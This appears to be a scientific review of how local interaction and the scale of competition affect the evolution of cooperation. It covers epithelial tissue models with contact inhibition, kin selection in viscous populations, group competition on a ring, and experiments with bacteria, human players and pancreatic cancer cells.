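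Cooperation on the Voronoi networks was very similar to cooperation on regular lattices with six neighbours. The lattices supported it at slightly higher costs when the midpoint was in the middle of its range. Archetti attributes part of this small difference to group size:

| Diffusion range, d | Group size, lattice | Average group size, Voronoi |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 20 |
| 3 | 37 | 42 |
| 5 | 91 | 109 |

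This agrees with Renton and Page's finding that irregular cell shapes have little effect in themselves. In Archetti's model, cooperation declined when the growth factor spread further or when making it reduced a cell's fitness more. Cooperation was somewhat more common when the growth factor's concentration fell gradually with distance than when it dropped to zero beyond d steps, mainly if the midpoint was low or high. The exact shape of the gradual fall mattered little.

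The two studies' thresholds are not comparable because Archetti measures whether cooperation persists rather than whether it can begin. In the mixed regime, a tissue that starts with 95% producers would settle into a mixture with many producers, while a lone producer in a tissue of non-producers would face an invasion barrier. The model can therefore show stable cooperation at a cost where a new cooperator is less likely than a neutral mutant to take over.

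Coggan and Page write that Renton and Page, like Archetti, found that steeper benefit functions enhance cooperation. But Archetti reports that cooperation declined with steepness, and in the tissue model the effect of steepness depends on the midpoint.

The figures for groups of seven are far from a prediction for real growth factors, judging by Archetti's estimates. In pancreatic cancer cells, the cost of producing IGF-II is about 0.2 of the benefit, so b/c is about 5. In the linear game with groups of seven, this is enough for cooperation to be favoured in the tissue model under either update rule, but not in a well-mixed population. But growth factors may spread much further than one cell. Archetti uses measurements of epidermal growth factor in the brain, where the concentration falls by half over 100 to 600 micrometres, or roughly 5 to 60 cell widths. A group would then contain at least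 about a hundred cells. Renton and Page acknowledge that larger groups tend to suppress cooperation, but did not simulate them.

Archetti models a drug that removes growth factor from a tumour as an increase in the midpoint h, since more cells must then produce the factor to achieve the same benefit. Tumour growth falls at first, but the share of producers may then rise to a new equilibrium at which the tumour can grow faster than before treatment, unless h rises far and fast enough to drive the producers extinct. In Renton and Page's model, raising h above 0.35 when the curve is steep makes it harder for a new producer to take over. The same drug could therefore hinder producers where they are rare and increase their share where they are already common.

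## Between local and global updating: cells that divide only when they have room

When a cell in an epithelium dies, its neighbours spread into the gap, and cells with more room are more likely to divide. Crowded cells divide more slowly, an effect called contact inhibition. This links births to nearby deaths, as the death-birth rule does, but more loosely and with a delay.

Renton added contact inhibition to the tissue model in the last research chapter of the 2021 thesis. Renton announced a paper based on that chapter, but none seems to have appeared, so the thesis remains the only source for the results.

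### A threshold for division

In this version of the model, cells push and pull on their neighbours as before, but births and deaths are separate events. Every cell dies at the same rate, 0.25 per day. A cell can divide only while its area is above a threshold, which is a fraction α of the area it would have if nothing squeezed or stretched it. Above the threshold, cells divide at a constant rate. (This α is unrelated to the repulsion strength in the grid models.)

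The number of cells therefore varies. Divisions outnumber deaths in a sparse sheet, where many cells have room, and deaths outnumber divisions in a crowded one. The number settles around a steady value, which Renton set to 100 by choosing the size of each sheet.

Inhibition is stronger when the rate ratio is lower. This ratio is the death rate divided by the division rate of a cell with room. In a steady sheet, divisions balance deaths, so the rate ratio also equals the average share of cells that have room. At a rate ratio of 0.7, about 70 cells in 100 can divide at any moment, compared with about one in 100 at a ratio of 0.01.

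Renton used the same donation game and selection strength as in the earlier tissue simulations. The game influences only which cell divides. At each division, the model picks one of the cells with room, with probability proportional to fitness, so a cell without room cannot divide, however high its payoff.

Renton combined three thresholds (0.8, 1.0 and 1.2) with eight rate ratios from 0.01 to 0.7, giving 24 parameter sets. Much lower thresholds produced unrealistic sheets with many triangular cells. For each set and each value of b/c, Renton ran 30,000 simulations from a single cooperator, and found the critical ratio by fitting a line to the fixation probabilities. The critical ratio again applies to both measures of success.

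### Counting extra divisions near a death

To measure how closely births follow deaths in space, Renton used a quantity that biologists had developed for skin, the background-corrected fate imbalance. For a death, the calculation has three steps:

1. List the cells that touch the dying cell.
2. Follow each of them until it divides, which counts as +1, or dies, which counts as −1, and add up the results.
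3. Subtract the sum that the same number of cells would have if they behaved like the sheet as a whole.

The third step removes effects unrelated to the death, such as a general burst of divisions in a sparse sheet.

Suppose the dying cell has six neighbours in a steady sheet. If deaths don't affect where cells divide, on average three neighbours will divide and three will die, so the coupling is 0. Under the death-birth rule, one neighbour divides at once and the other five are equally likely to divide or die. On average 3.5 then divide and 2.5 die, so the coupling is 1. Renton's simulations of the decoupled and death-birth rules gave the same values.

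With contact inhibition, the coupling builds up over about a day and then stays constant. It is small when inhibition is weak and grows as the rate ratio falls, and the threshold α affects it only slightly. A second measure, the distance between a death and the next division, shrinks as inhibition becomes stronger, which is consistent with the first measure.

The same calculation for the neighbours of a dividing cell gives 0 under both the decoupled and death-birth rules. With contact inhibition, the result can be negative, probably because the new cells take up room their neighbours would have needed. When inhibition is strong, the result becomes positive, especially at α = 1.2. Renton suggests that one death can then make room for two or more divisions close together.

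### Stronger inhibition makes cooperation harder

When inhibition is weak, the critical ratio for the donation game is a little above the 2.8 of decoupled updating, whatever the threshold. As inhibition strengthens, the ratio rises towards the 7.3 of death-birth updating, but where the rise begins depends on α.

The table gives the average cell area as a share of the preferred area, which follows from the sheet sizes Renton used. Cells are compressed when this share is below 1 and stretched when it is above 1. The last two columns are for a rate ratio of 0.1.

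| Threshold α | Average cell area, strongest to weakest inhibition | Critical ratio rises steeply at rate ratios | Critical ratio, donation game | Linear public goods game, groups of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.71 to 0.84 | below about 0.06 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.86 to 1.08 | in between | in between | in between |
| 1.2 | 1.00 to 1.31 | below about 0.3 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Renton did not simulate public goods games with contact inhibition. The values in the last column come from the conversion formula for lattices. The corresponding values are 2.2 for decoupled updating and about 3.8 for death-birth updating. Nobody has calculated the critical ratios for S-shaped benefits.

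In a compressed sheet, cooperation keeps most of its advantage until fewer than about 6% of cells have room to divide. In a stretched sheet, it begins to lose that advantage when about 30% have room.

### Coupling without local competition

The coupling between deaths and divisions is almost the same at α = 0.8 and α = 1.2, so it cannot explain the gap between 3.8 and 4.8. Renton also ruled out a difference in clustering. In simulations without selection at a rate ratio of 0.1, cooperators had the same average share of cooperating neighbours at both thresholds, whether the count included all cells or only those with room.

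Renton's proposed explanation is that a death can determine where the next division happens without making neighbours compete. If a death gives room to all the surrounding cells, they compete with one another to divide, much as they do under the death-birth rule, and cooperators do worse than under global updating. If only one neighbour gains enough room, the shape of the sheet around the gap, rather than payoff, has determined which one it is. That neighbour then competes with cells that have room elsewhere in the sheet, as under global updating.

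Compression makes the second case more likely. Cells in a compressed sheet vary less in area, so a death tends to bring few of them above the threshold at once. Stretched sheets have sparser patches where several cells can pass it together. Renton counted how many of the cells with room had no neighbour with room, and found more of them at α = 0.8 than at α = 1.2 for rate ratios between 0.06 and 0.3.

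This evidence is indirect. Renton reports the difference in isolation only for that middle range, but the critical ratios depend strongly on α at all rate ratios below about 0.2. Renton also writes that no strong evidence explains the effect of α. A more direct test would record, at each division, how far apart the competing cells are and whether they share a group.

### Contact inhibition on a ring

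Renton repeated the simulations on a ring of cells, where a cell's length replaces its area. For a ring of 100 cells, the formulas for the donation game give critical ratios of 2.04 under death-birth updating and 1.12 under the shift rule, which is the decoupled rule in one dimension. The thesis gives 2.02 and 1.11, but the discrepancy does not affect the comparison.

On the ring, the critical ratio again rises as inhibition strengthens, but it does not depend on α. This is because the springs on a cell's two sides pull in opposite directions, so their natural length cancels out and only the difference between the two gaps matters. A ring of compressed cells therefore behaves like a ring of stretched ones, with the same relative variation in cell length. This supports Renton's view that α acts in the sheet by changing how much cell areas vary.

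The critical ratio also depends on how fast the tissue settles. When Renton made the springs ten times stiffer, the critical ratio fell at every rate ratio, towards the value for the shift rule. Stiff springs quickly spread the space left by a death among all the cells, so either every cell has room or none has. The spatial coupling then disappears, even though contact inhibition is as strong as before.

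At rate ratios below 0.06, the critical ratio on the ring was higher than under death-birth updating, which Renton had expected to be the worst case. The thesis does not explain why.

A possible reason is when payoffs are calculated. Under the death-birth rule, the two competing cells are two places apart, because the dying cell is still between them. In the contact-inhibition model, the dead cell disappears first, and the two cells become neighbours before either divides. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and a defector dies at the border of a block of cooperators. Under the death-birth rule, a cooperator earning 0.5 competes with a defector earning 0. In the contact-inhibition model, the cooperator still earns 0.5, but the defector now touches it and earns 1.5.

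If only these two cells competed, the defector would always earn c more, so no benefit would be large enough for cooperation to succeed, as under the birth-death rule. But competition with cells elsewhere on the ring would keep the critical ratio finite. No simulation has tested this reasoning.

### Measurements in real tissue

Renton estimates the rate ratio for real cells from studies of a line of dog kidney cells that biologists often grow in culture. Cells with room divide at about 0.067 per hour and cells in a steady layer die at about 0.02 per day, which gives a rate ratio of 0.012. This is at the low end of the simulated range, where the critical ratio rises steeply even in compressed sheets.

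Puliafito, Hufnagel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective and single cell behavior in epithelial contact inhibition*, filmed the same kind of cells for up to three weeks. They also report about 0.02 deaths per cell per day, and an average cell cycle of 0.75 days in freely growing colonies, which would make the rate ratio about 0.015. Their results support two assumptions of Renton's model:

- Contact by itself does not stop division. Cells in small colonies touched one another for days and kept dividing at full speed. Division slowed only after the colony could no longer spread fast enough and its cells became smaller.
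- Inhibition is local. In layers of uneven density, fast-moving cells and cells that had stopped dividing existed side by side.

Other findings fit the model less well. Division slowed gradually as cell area decreased, falling to half its full rate at about 170 square micrometres. The cells ended up with an average area of about 35 square micrometres, a fifth of that value. In Renton's sheets with the strongest inhibition, the average cell is just 12% to 16% below the threshold.

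In a layer this crowded, one death could hardly give a neighbour enough room to pass a sharp threshold. If six neighbours shared the dead cell's 35 square micrometres equally, each would grow to about 41 square micrometres. On the curve that Puliafito and colleagues fitted, assuming it holds for such small cells, this would nearly double their division rate. But the other cells in the layer could still divide at the lower rate, so the neighbours would compete with distant cells as well as with each other. A gradual response could therefore weaken the link between strong inhibition and local competition.

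The best direct measurements of coupling come from skin. Stem cells in the epidermis, the outer layer of the skin, sit in its bottom layer and leave that layer when they specialise, which counts as a death in the model. Renton cites measured couplings of about 0.4 to 0.8, with cells dividing after a neighbour left. In the model, these values occur at rate ratios below 0.3, where α matters most.

*Gradual differentiation uncoupled from cell cycle exit generates heterogeneity* worked backwards from divisions to earlier losses. It counted the cells that left or divided within 10 micrometres, about one cell width, of a dividing cell in the days before it divided. On average the area had lost one cell, whether the dividing cell was an ordinary stem cell or had already begun to specialise.

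Neither kind of measurement shows how many neighbours competed for the gap. *A Scarless Healing Tale*, a review of healing in skin, mouth and oesophagus, describes a departing cell's neighbours as competing to fill its place. If they do, skin would resemble Renton's stretched sheets more than the compressed ones, although this competition need not depend on a shared good.

### Deaths that depend on crowding

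In Renton's model, crowding prevents births but does not cause deaths, whereas in real epithelia it can do both. *Crowding induces live cell extrusion to maintain homeostatic cell numbers in epithelia* (2012) found that crowded sheets push out living cells. According to *AGS3 antagonizes LGN to balance oriented cell divisions and cell fate choices*, the loss of a cell in adult epidermis leads to a nearby division, while in embryos division seems to drive neighbouring cells out.

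The order of division and death could matter a great deal for cooperation. A division that pushes out a neighbour resembles the birth-death rule, under which cooperation in the donation game fails however large the benefit. Renton left out such deaths because the available evidence suggested that crowding acts mainly on division in steady tissues and mainly on cell loss in developing ones. A tissue where crowding affects both might have a higher critical ratio than any of the 24 parameter sets.

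More detailed models of crowding have been used to study other questions. *Cell-scale biophysical determinants of cell competition in epithelia* fits films of kidney cells with a model in which growth slows smoothly with crowding and the chance of death rises with local density. When normal cells competed with cells lacking the protein scribble, the outcome depended mainly on the density at which each type stopped increasing, and differences in growth rate did not change which type won. Cells that produce growth factor could therefore spread for reasons unrelated to cooperation if they also tolerated crowding better.

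*Universal principles of cell population growth follow from local contact inhibition* (Kimmel, Marzban and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule on a grid, where a cell divides only if at least one neighbouring site is empty and cells die at a constant rate. The paper shows that this rule can produce five classical laws of tumour growth, and that which law appears depends largely on how often cells move between divisions. All the cells follow the same rules and play no game, so the model does not give a critical ratio.

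### What remains unmeasured

The most important missing number is α. Renton proposes estimating it from the variation in cell area if a direct measurement proves too difficult. The threshold may not be on area, since in other experiments tension or mechanical energy predicted the length of the cell cycle better than a cell's size or shape.

Of the two tissues with data, the kidney cells have a rate ratio but no measured coupling, and the skin cells have a coupling but no measured rate of division without inhibition. Measuring both the rate ratio and the coupling in one tissue would test whether the model links them correctly.

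It is also unclear how a dead cell's space passes to its neighbours. In the model, springs redistribute the space. Their stiffness had an effect in the ring simulations, which suggests that the speed of redistribution matters. Renton did not vary the stiffness in the two-dimensional sheet with contact inhibition, and suggests repeating the simulations in a vertex model, which tracks the corners of cells instead of their centres.

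Cancer cells often lose contact inhibition, which should weaken the coupling between births and deaths and make cooperation easier than in the surrounding healthy tissue. The size of this effect would depend on how strongly the tumour is compressed or stretched and how tight the coupling was to begin with.

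## The scale of competition in group models and experiments

The low critical ratios of the tissue model support the general claim that cooperation does best when individuals interact locally and compete globally. Biologists have also examined this claim in animals, plants and microbes, usually in terms of relatedness.

William Hamilton argued in 1964 that altruism evolves more easily when organisms stay close to where they were born, because their neighbours are then often relatives. Under his rule, an act spreads if rb > c, where c is the actor's cost, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is 1 for a genetically identical individual and 0 for a random member of the population. But relatives that stay close also compete for space and resources.

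### When helping relatives gains nothing

In *Altruism in viscous populations*, Peter Taylor (1992) calculated how these two effects balance. His population is infinite and consists of patches with N breeding females each. An altruistic female produces a benefit b at a cost c to herself, and all N females on the patch share the benefit equally, as in the linear public goods game. The females then produce offspring and die. Each offspring stays on its patch with probability s, or moves to a distant patch where it has no relatives. The offspring on each patch compete for its N breeding places.

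Let R be a female's average relatedness to the offspring born on her patch, including her own. When reproduction is asexual, her altruism has three effects:

- She has c fewer offspring of her own, with relatedness 1.
- The patch produces b more offspring, with relatedness R.
- Of the b − c extra offspring, a share s stay and displace others. A displaced offspring was born on the patch with probability s, and its relatedness is then R.

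The total effect is

W = bR − c − s²(b − c)R.

Two offspring born on the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/N. If they don't, both mothers were born on the patch with probability s², and their relatedness is again R. Therefore

R = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N)·s²R, which rearranges to R − s²R = (1 − s²R)/N.

Substituting this into W gives

W = (1 − s²R)(b/N − c).

The first factor is always positive, so altruism spreads only if b/N is greater than c. A contributor must get back more from its own contribution than it gives up, just as in a large population with random groups.

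In a patch of seven with s = 0.9, b = 5 and c = 1, R is 0.467, so Hamilton's rule without competition predicts a net gain of 2.336 − 1 = 1.336. Subtracting 1.514 for the displaced relatives gives a net loss of 0.178. The next table shows the critical benefit-to-cost ratio for a patch of seven with and without this competition.

| Share of offspring that stay | Relatedness R | Critical b/c, ignoring competition | Critical b/c, with competition |
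|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 7 |

Taylor wanted to explain why, in a simulation from the same year, altruists on a grid did no better than in a well-mixed population, however far their offspring moved. Patches of altruists were productive, but they could not export their extra offspring, and selfish neighbours easily invaded them.

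*Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) points out that Hamilton's rule still works if one measures relatedness relative to local competitors. In Taylor's model, this adjusted relatedness is (R − s²R)/(1 − s²R), which equals 1/N for every s.

The birth-death rule on lattices gives the same large-population ratio, N. The death-birth rule roughly halves it, so local competition does not always cancel the whole benefit. Under the death-birth rule only one individual dies at a time, rather than the entire generation as in Taylor's model, and a cooperator remains more closely related to its neighbours than to the competitors two places away.

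Taylor also considers the case where each female has k offspring, who play the game with each other before they disperse. The condition is still b/N > c, although each of the kN players gets back only b/(kN). With seven females and ten offspring each, groups of 70 can sustain cooperation when b/c is above 7, whereas random groups of 70 would need b/c above 70. The threshold is lower because the offspring interact while they are still among relatives and compete after many of them have left.

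### Room to expand

Taylor, in *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, shows that cooperation is not helped when offspring travel further to escape competition with relatives. He considers individuals at fixed sites in one, two or three dimensions, with any pattern of dispersal that is the same everywhere. If every site is equally good and the population has no room to grow locally, an individual's effects on its neighbours' fitness cancel exactly, and selection depends only on its effect on its own fitness. Dispersing further reduces competition between relatives, but it also makes neighbours less related, and the two changes balance.

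Local competition eases when a place can hold more individuals as more are born there, which Taylor calls elasticity. He doubts that this can last, since a patch eventually fills up. The tissue model's decoupled rule avoids this limit because a death elsewhere in the sheet offsets each extra cell, so a cluster of cooperators can keep growing.

This distinction also matters for models of human behaviour, in which strategies spread by imitation. Suppose that players on a lattice play with their neighbours but copy successful players from anywhere in the population. Interaction is then local and competition global, as under the shift rule, but a copied strategy appears far from its source. Without selection, n cooperators are equally likely to occupy any n places, so they have no more cooperating neighbours than in a well-mixed population.

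Under weak selection, the critical ratios are therefore exactly those of a well-mixed population, both for cooperation to be favoured and for it to be beneficial. For the linear game on a square lattice of 100, with groups of five, cooperation needs a b/c above

- 5.2 with global imitation
- 5.2 with random groups
- about 3.2 with the shift rule and no repulsion between types
- 2.6 with the death-birth rule

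Global imitation therefore removes the benefit of the lattice entirely. Under strong selection, payoffs also affect where cooperators survive, so this argument no longer applies and simulations could give a different result.

### Groups that compete with neighbouring groups

Local competition can also cancel the benefits of cooperation when whole groups compete. Most models of group selection assume that every group competes equally with every other. In *The cancellation effect at the group level*, Aslıhan Akdeniz and Matthijs van Veelen arrange the groups in a ring instead. Their model has m groups of N individuals and three kinds of event:

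- **Individual birth.** A random group gains an offspring of one member and loses a random member. Cooperators are less likely to reproduce, because they pay the cost c.
- **Group birth.** A group produces a copy of itself. Its chance of doing so rises with b times its share of cooperators.
- **Migration.** Two individuals from neighbouring groups swap places.

In the birth-death version, the copy replaces a neighbouring group or, with probability 1/m, its own parent, which changes nothing. In the shift version, a random group anywhere on the ring disappears, and the groups between it and the copy each move along by one place.

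Let x be the number of individual births per group birth, rₛ the relatedness between two members of the same group, and r₁ the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. Under weak selection, Akdeniz and van Veelen find that selection supports cooperation when b/c is above

- x·((N − 1)/N)·(1 − rₛ)/(1 + (N − 1)rₛ) under the shift rule
- x·((N − 1)/N)·(m/(m − 1))·(1 − rₛ)/(1 + (N − 1)rₛ − N·r₁) under the birth-death rule

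The expression 1 + (N − 1)rₛ adds up a cooperator's relatedness to everyone in its group, including itself. They all gain when the group reproduces. Under birth-death, a copy of the group displaces a neighbouring group, whose N members, each with relatedness r₁ to the cooperator, count as a loss.

The next table gives critical ratios for 50 groups of ten, calculated from the model's rules rather than taken from the paper. There are ten individual births for every group birth, so an individual is equally likely to die through either kind of event.

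| Share of events that are migration | Birth-death | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| close to 100% | 9.2 | 9.2 |

These ratios can be below 1 because the cost affects competition within groups and the benefit affects competition between them. They therefore cannot be compared with the ratios for public goods games on lattices.

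At 10% migration, local competition between groups makes the required benefit about four times as large. Members of the same group are more closely related under birth-death (0.785) than under the shift rule (0.640), which by itself would help cooperation. But members of neighbouring groups also have a relatedness of 0.706. Those who gain have a total relatedness of 8.06, and the group they displace has a total of 7.06, so nearly all the benefit disappears.

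With almost no migration, nearly every group consists of a single type. The choice between the two rules then affects how quickly one type replaces the other, but not which type is more likely to win. With very frequent migration, neighbours are no more related than strangers, and both rules give the well-mixed result. Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that, with more than three groups, the ratio is always higher under birth-death. Their simulations with stronger selection show a similar gap.

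The result also affects field studies, where researchers often measure how much groups of animals or people differ genetically and use this to estimate how large a benefit cooperation would need. That method assumes groups compete globally. If they compete mainly with their neighbours, the method underestimates the benefit required, and researchers cannot tell from the genetic data alone how local the competition is.

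### Bacteria that share iron

Relatedness and local competition usually increase together when organisms move less, which makes their effects hard to separate in nature. In 2004, three biologists separated them in the laboratory with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that releases molecules called siderophores to collect iron. They used a strain that makes the siderophore pyoverdine and a mutant that doesn't. Pyoverdine is green, so they could tell the two strains' colonies apart by colour.

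They first confirmed that pyoverdine behaves like a public good. Where iron was plentiful, the mutant outcompeted the producer, which shows that making pyoverdine lowers a cell's own fitness. Where iron was scarce, cultures with producers grew denser than those without, and the mutant grew better in mixed culture than alone.

Each experimental population consisted of 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of the two strains. The biologists combined two levels of relatedness with two scales of competition:

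- For high relatedness they started each tube with a single clone, and for low relatedness with two.
- For global competition they mixed the contents of all 12 tubes and picked random colonies to start the next round, so a dense tube contributed more. For local competition, every tube contributed the same number of colonies.

Suppose that six tubes hold only producers and six hold only mutants, and that the producers grow twice as dense. With global competition, producers make up two thirds of the colonies for the next round. With local competition, they still make up half, despite their higher growth.

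Each of the four combinations of relatedness and scale of competition had four replicates. Each round lasted 24 hours, or about seven generations, and the six transfers covered roughly 42 generations. Producers did better with high relatedness and with global competition, and both effects were highly significant. Relatedness mattered less when competition was local (P = 0.019). Relatedness, the scale of competition and their interaction explained 94% of the variation in the share of producers. Producers increased significantly in only one of the four combinations, mutants increased in two, and one showed no significant change.

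This is the clearest experimental support for "interact locally, compete globally", but the global treatment also mixed the cells thoroughly between rounds. The treatment preserved the benefits of relatedness only because the biologists started each new tube from one or two clones. In the tissue model, relatives stay together without that intervention.

The experiment also measured how the share of producers changed from a starting value of one half. This shows the direction of selection in mixtures with many cells of both types. It doesn't cover the early stages of an invasion or give fixation probabilities, so it doesn't show whether production is beneficial or favoured.

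Measuring fixation probabilities directly would take a very large experiment. Distinguishing a fixation probability of 1.3% from the neutral 1% in populations of 100 cells would require starting more than 5,000 populations, each with one producer, and following them all until only one type was left. The biologists started each tube with about a million cells.

### How bacteria spread

*Limited dispersal, budding dispersal, and cooperation* (2009) tested Taylor's prediction with the same species and the same kind of public good. Limiting dispersal did not favour siderophore production, because it increased both relatedness and competition between relatives. Production did increase when the bacteria dispersed in groups, or budded, because budding kept relatives together while moving them away from other relatives. Gardner and West had explained this effect with a model in *Demography, altruism,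 and the benefits of budding*, and noted that budding occurs at every level of biological organisation, from early protocells to cooperatively breeding vertebrates.

Budding resembles the shift version of the ring of groups, in which a group sends out a copy without necessarily displacing its neighbours. Long-range dispersal by individuals reduces competition between relatives only by separating them, a problem that both budding and the shift version avoid.

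Another way to weaken the cancellation is for individuals to leave crowded places more often. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* finds that selection favours this behaviour when individuals can respond to local density. Altruistic neighbourhoods produce more offspring, so more leave, and those that stay face less competition from relatives. The paper predicts more altruism in populations with less dispersal overall. According to the paper, no clear empirical examples of the full relationship are known, but it could be tested in microbes.

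A more recent experiment let *P. aeruginosa* evolve for 1,200 generations in nine environments. Selection for pyoverdine production was particularly strong where individual bacteria dispersed less. This seems to conflict with the 2009 result, but the two experiments tested different things. The later one tracked how much pyoverdine the bacteria evolved to make, and cheating was rarely important in it. Non-producers reached high frequency only in liquid medium with little iron. Adding iron, which reduces the metabolic burden of making pyoverdine, led to selection for bacteria that made more of it.

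In natural communities, other species may also use the public good. O'Brien, Hesse and colleagues (2018), in *No effect of intraspecific relatedness on public goods cooperation*, show in a simple model that relatedness within a species matters less when this happens. They tested this with *P. aeruginosa* in a community of compost microbes, where siderophores also made the surroundings less toxic for other species. Non-producers could grow regardless of relatedness.

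*Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota* discusses this finding as one of the main objections to applying kin selection to microbes. Another is that some strains' receptors accept only their own siderophores, which makes a public good partly private and a weapon against competitors. Production can then be lower when relatedness is higher. The paper nevertheless concludes that kin selection explains cooperation among gut bacteria. Its evidence concerns relatedness and does not show whether the bacteria compete locally or globally.

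### People playing for prizes

The scale of competition can also matter among unrelated players. If a player's success depends on doing better than its partner, helping the partner is self-defeating. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, two players who always cooperate have 30 points each after ten rounds, and two who always defect have 10 each. If the prize goes to the better player in each pair, both pairs tie, so the cooperators gain nothing from their higher scores. If it goes to the highest scorers in the whole room, the cooperators win.

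Researchers tested this in 2006 by having people play the prisoner's dilemma for cash prizes under relatively local or relatively global competition. Players cooperated less when competition was local. They were adjusting their behaviour to the rules of the contest, so the experiment supports the logic of the argument but provides little evidence about how a cooperative type would spread by reproduction.

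Competition between groups can have a similar effect to global competition between individuals, because cooperative groups do better against other groups. Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, argue that competition between groups can reduce or even outweigh the cost of cooperating within a group. When successful groups spread by replacing others, Akdeniz and van Veelen's model adds the condition that the rival groups must not be too similar.

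### Growth factor in pancreatic cancer cells

Archetti and colleagues mixed pancreatic tumour cells that produce the growth factor IGF-II with cells whose IGF-II gene had been knocked out, and followed the proportions of the two types. They did not vary relatedness or the scale of competition, but they examined how the benefit depends on the amount of growth factor, a relationship that tissue models otherwise have to assume.

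The response to IGF-II was S-shaped, as Archetti expects for biological molecules in general (*Stable Heterogeneity for the Production of Diffusible Factors in Cell Populations*).

Archetti and colleagues found that producers and non-producers each had an advantage when rare, and that the two coexisted stably. This matches the coexistence regime of a public goods game with a nonlinear benefit, and shows that a tumour can keep both types even if neither needs the other to survive.

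Stable coexistence doesn't determine whether production is beneficial or favoured, since both depend on one type eventually taking over. For example, in the threshold game where one cooperator is enough, a stable mixture can exist whether or not cooperation is favoured.
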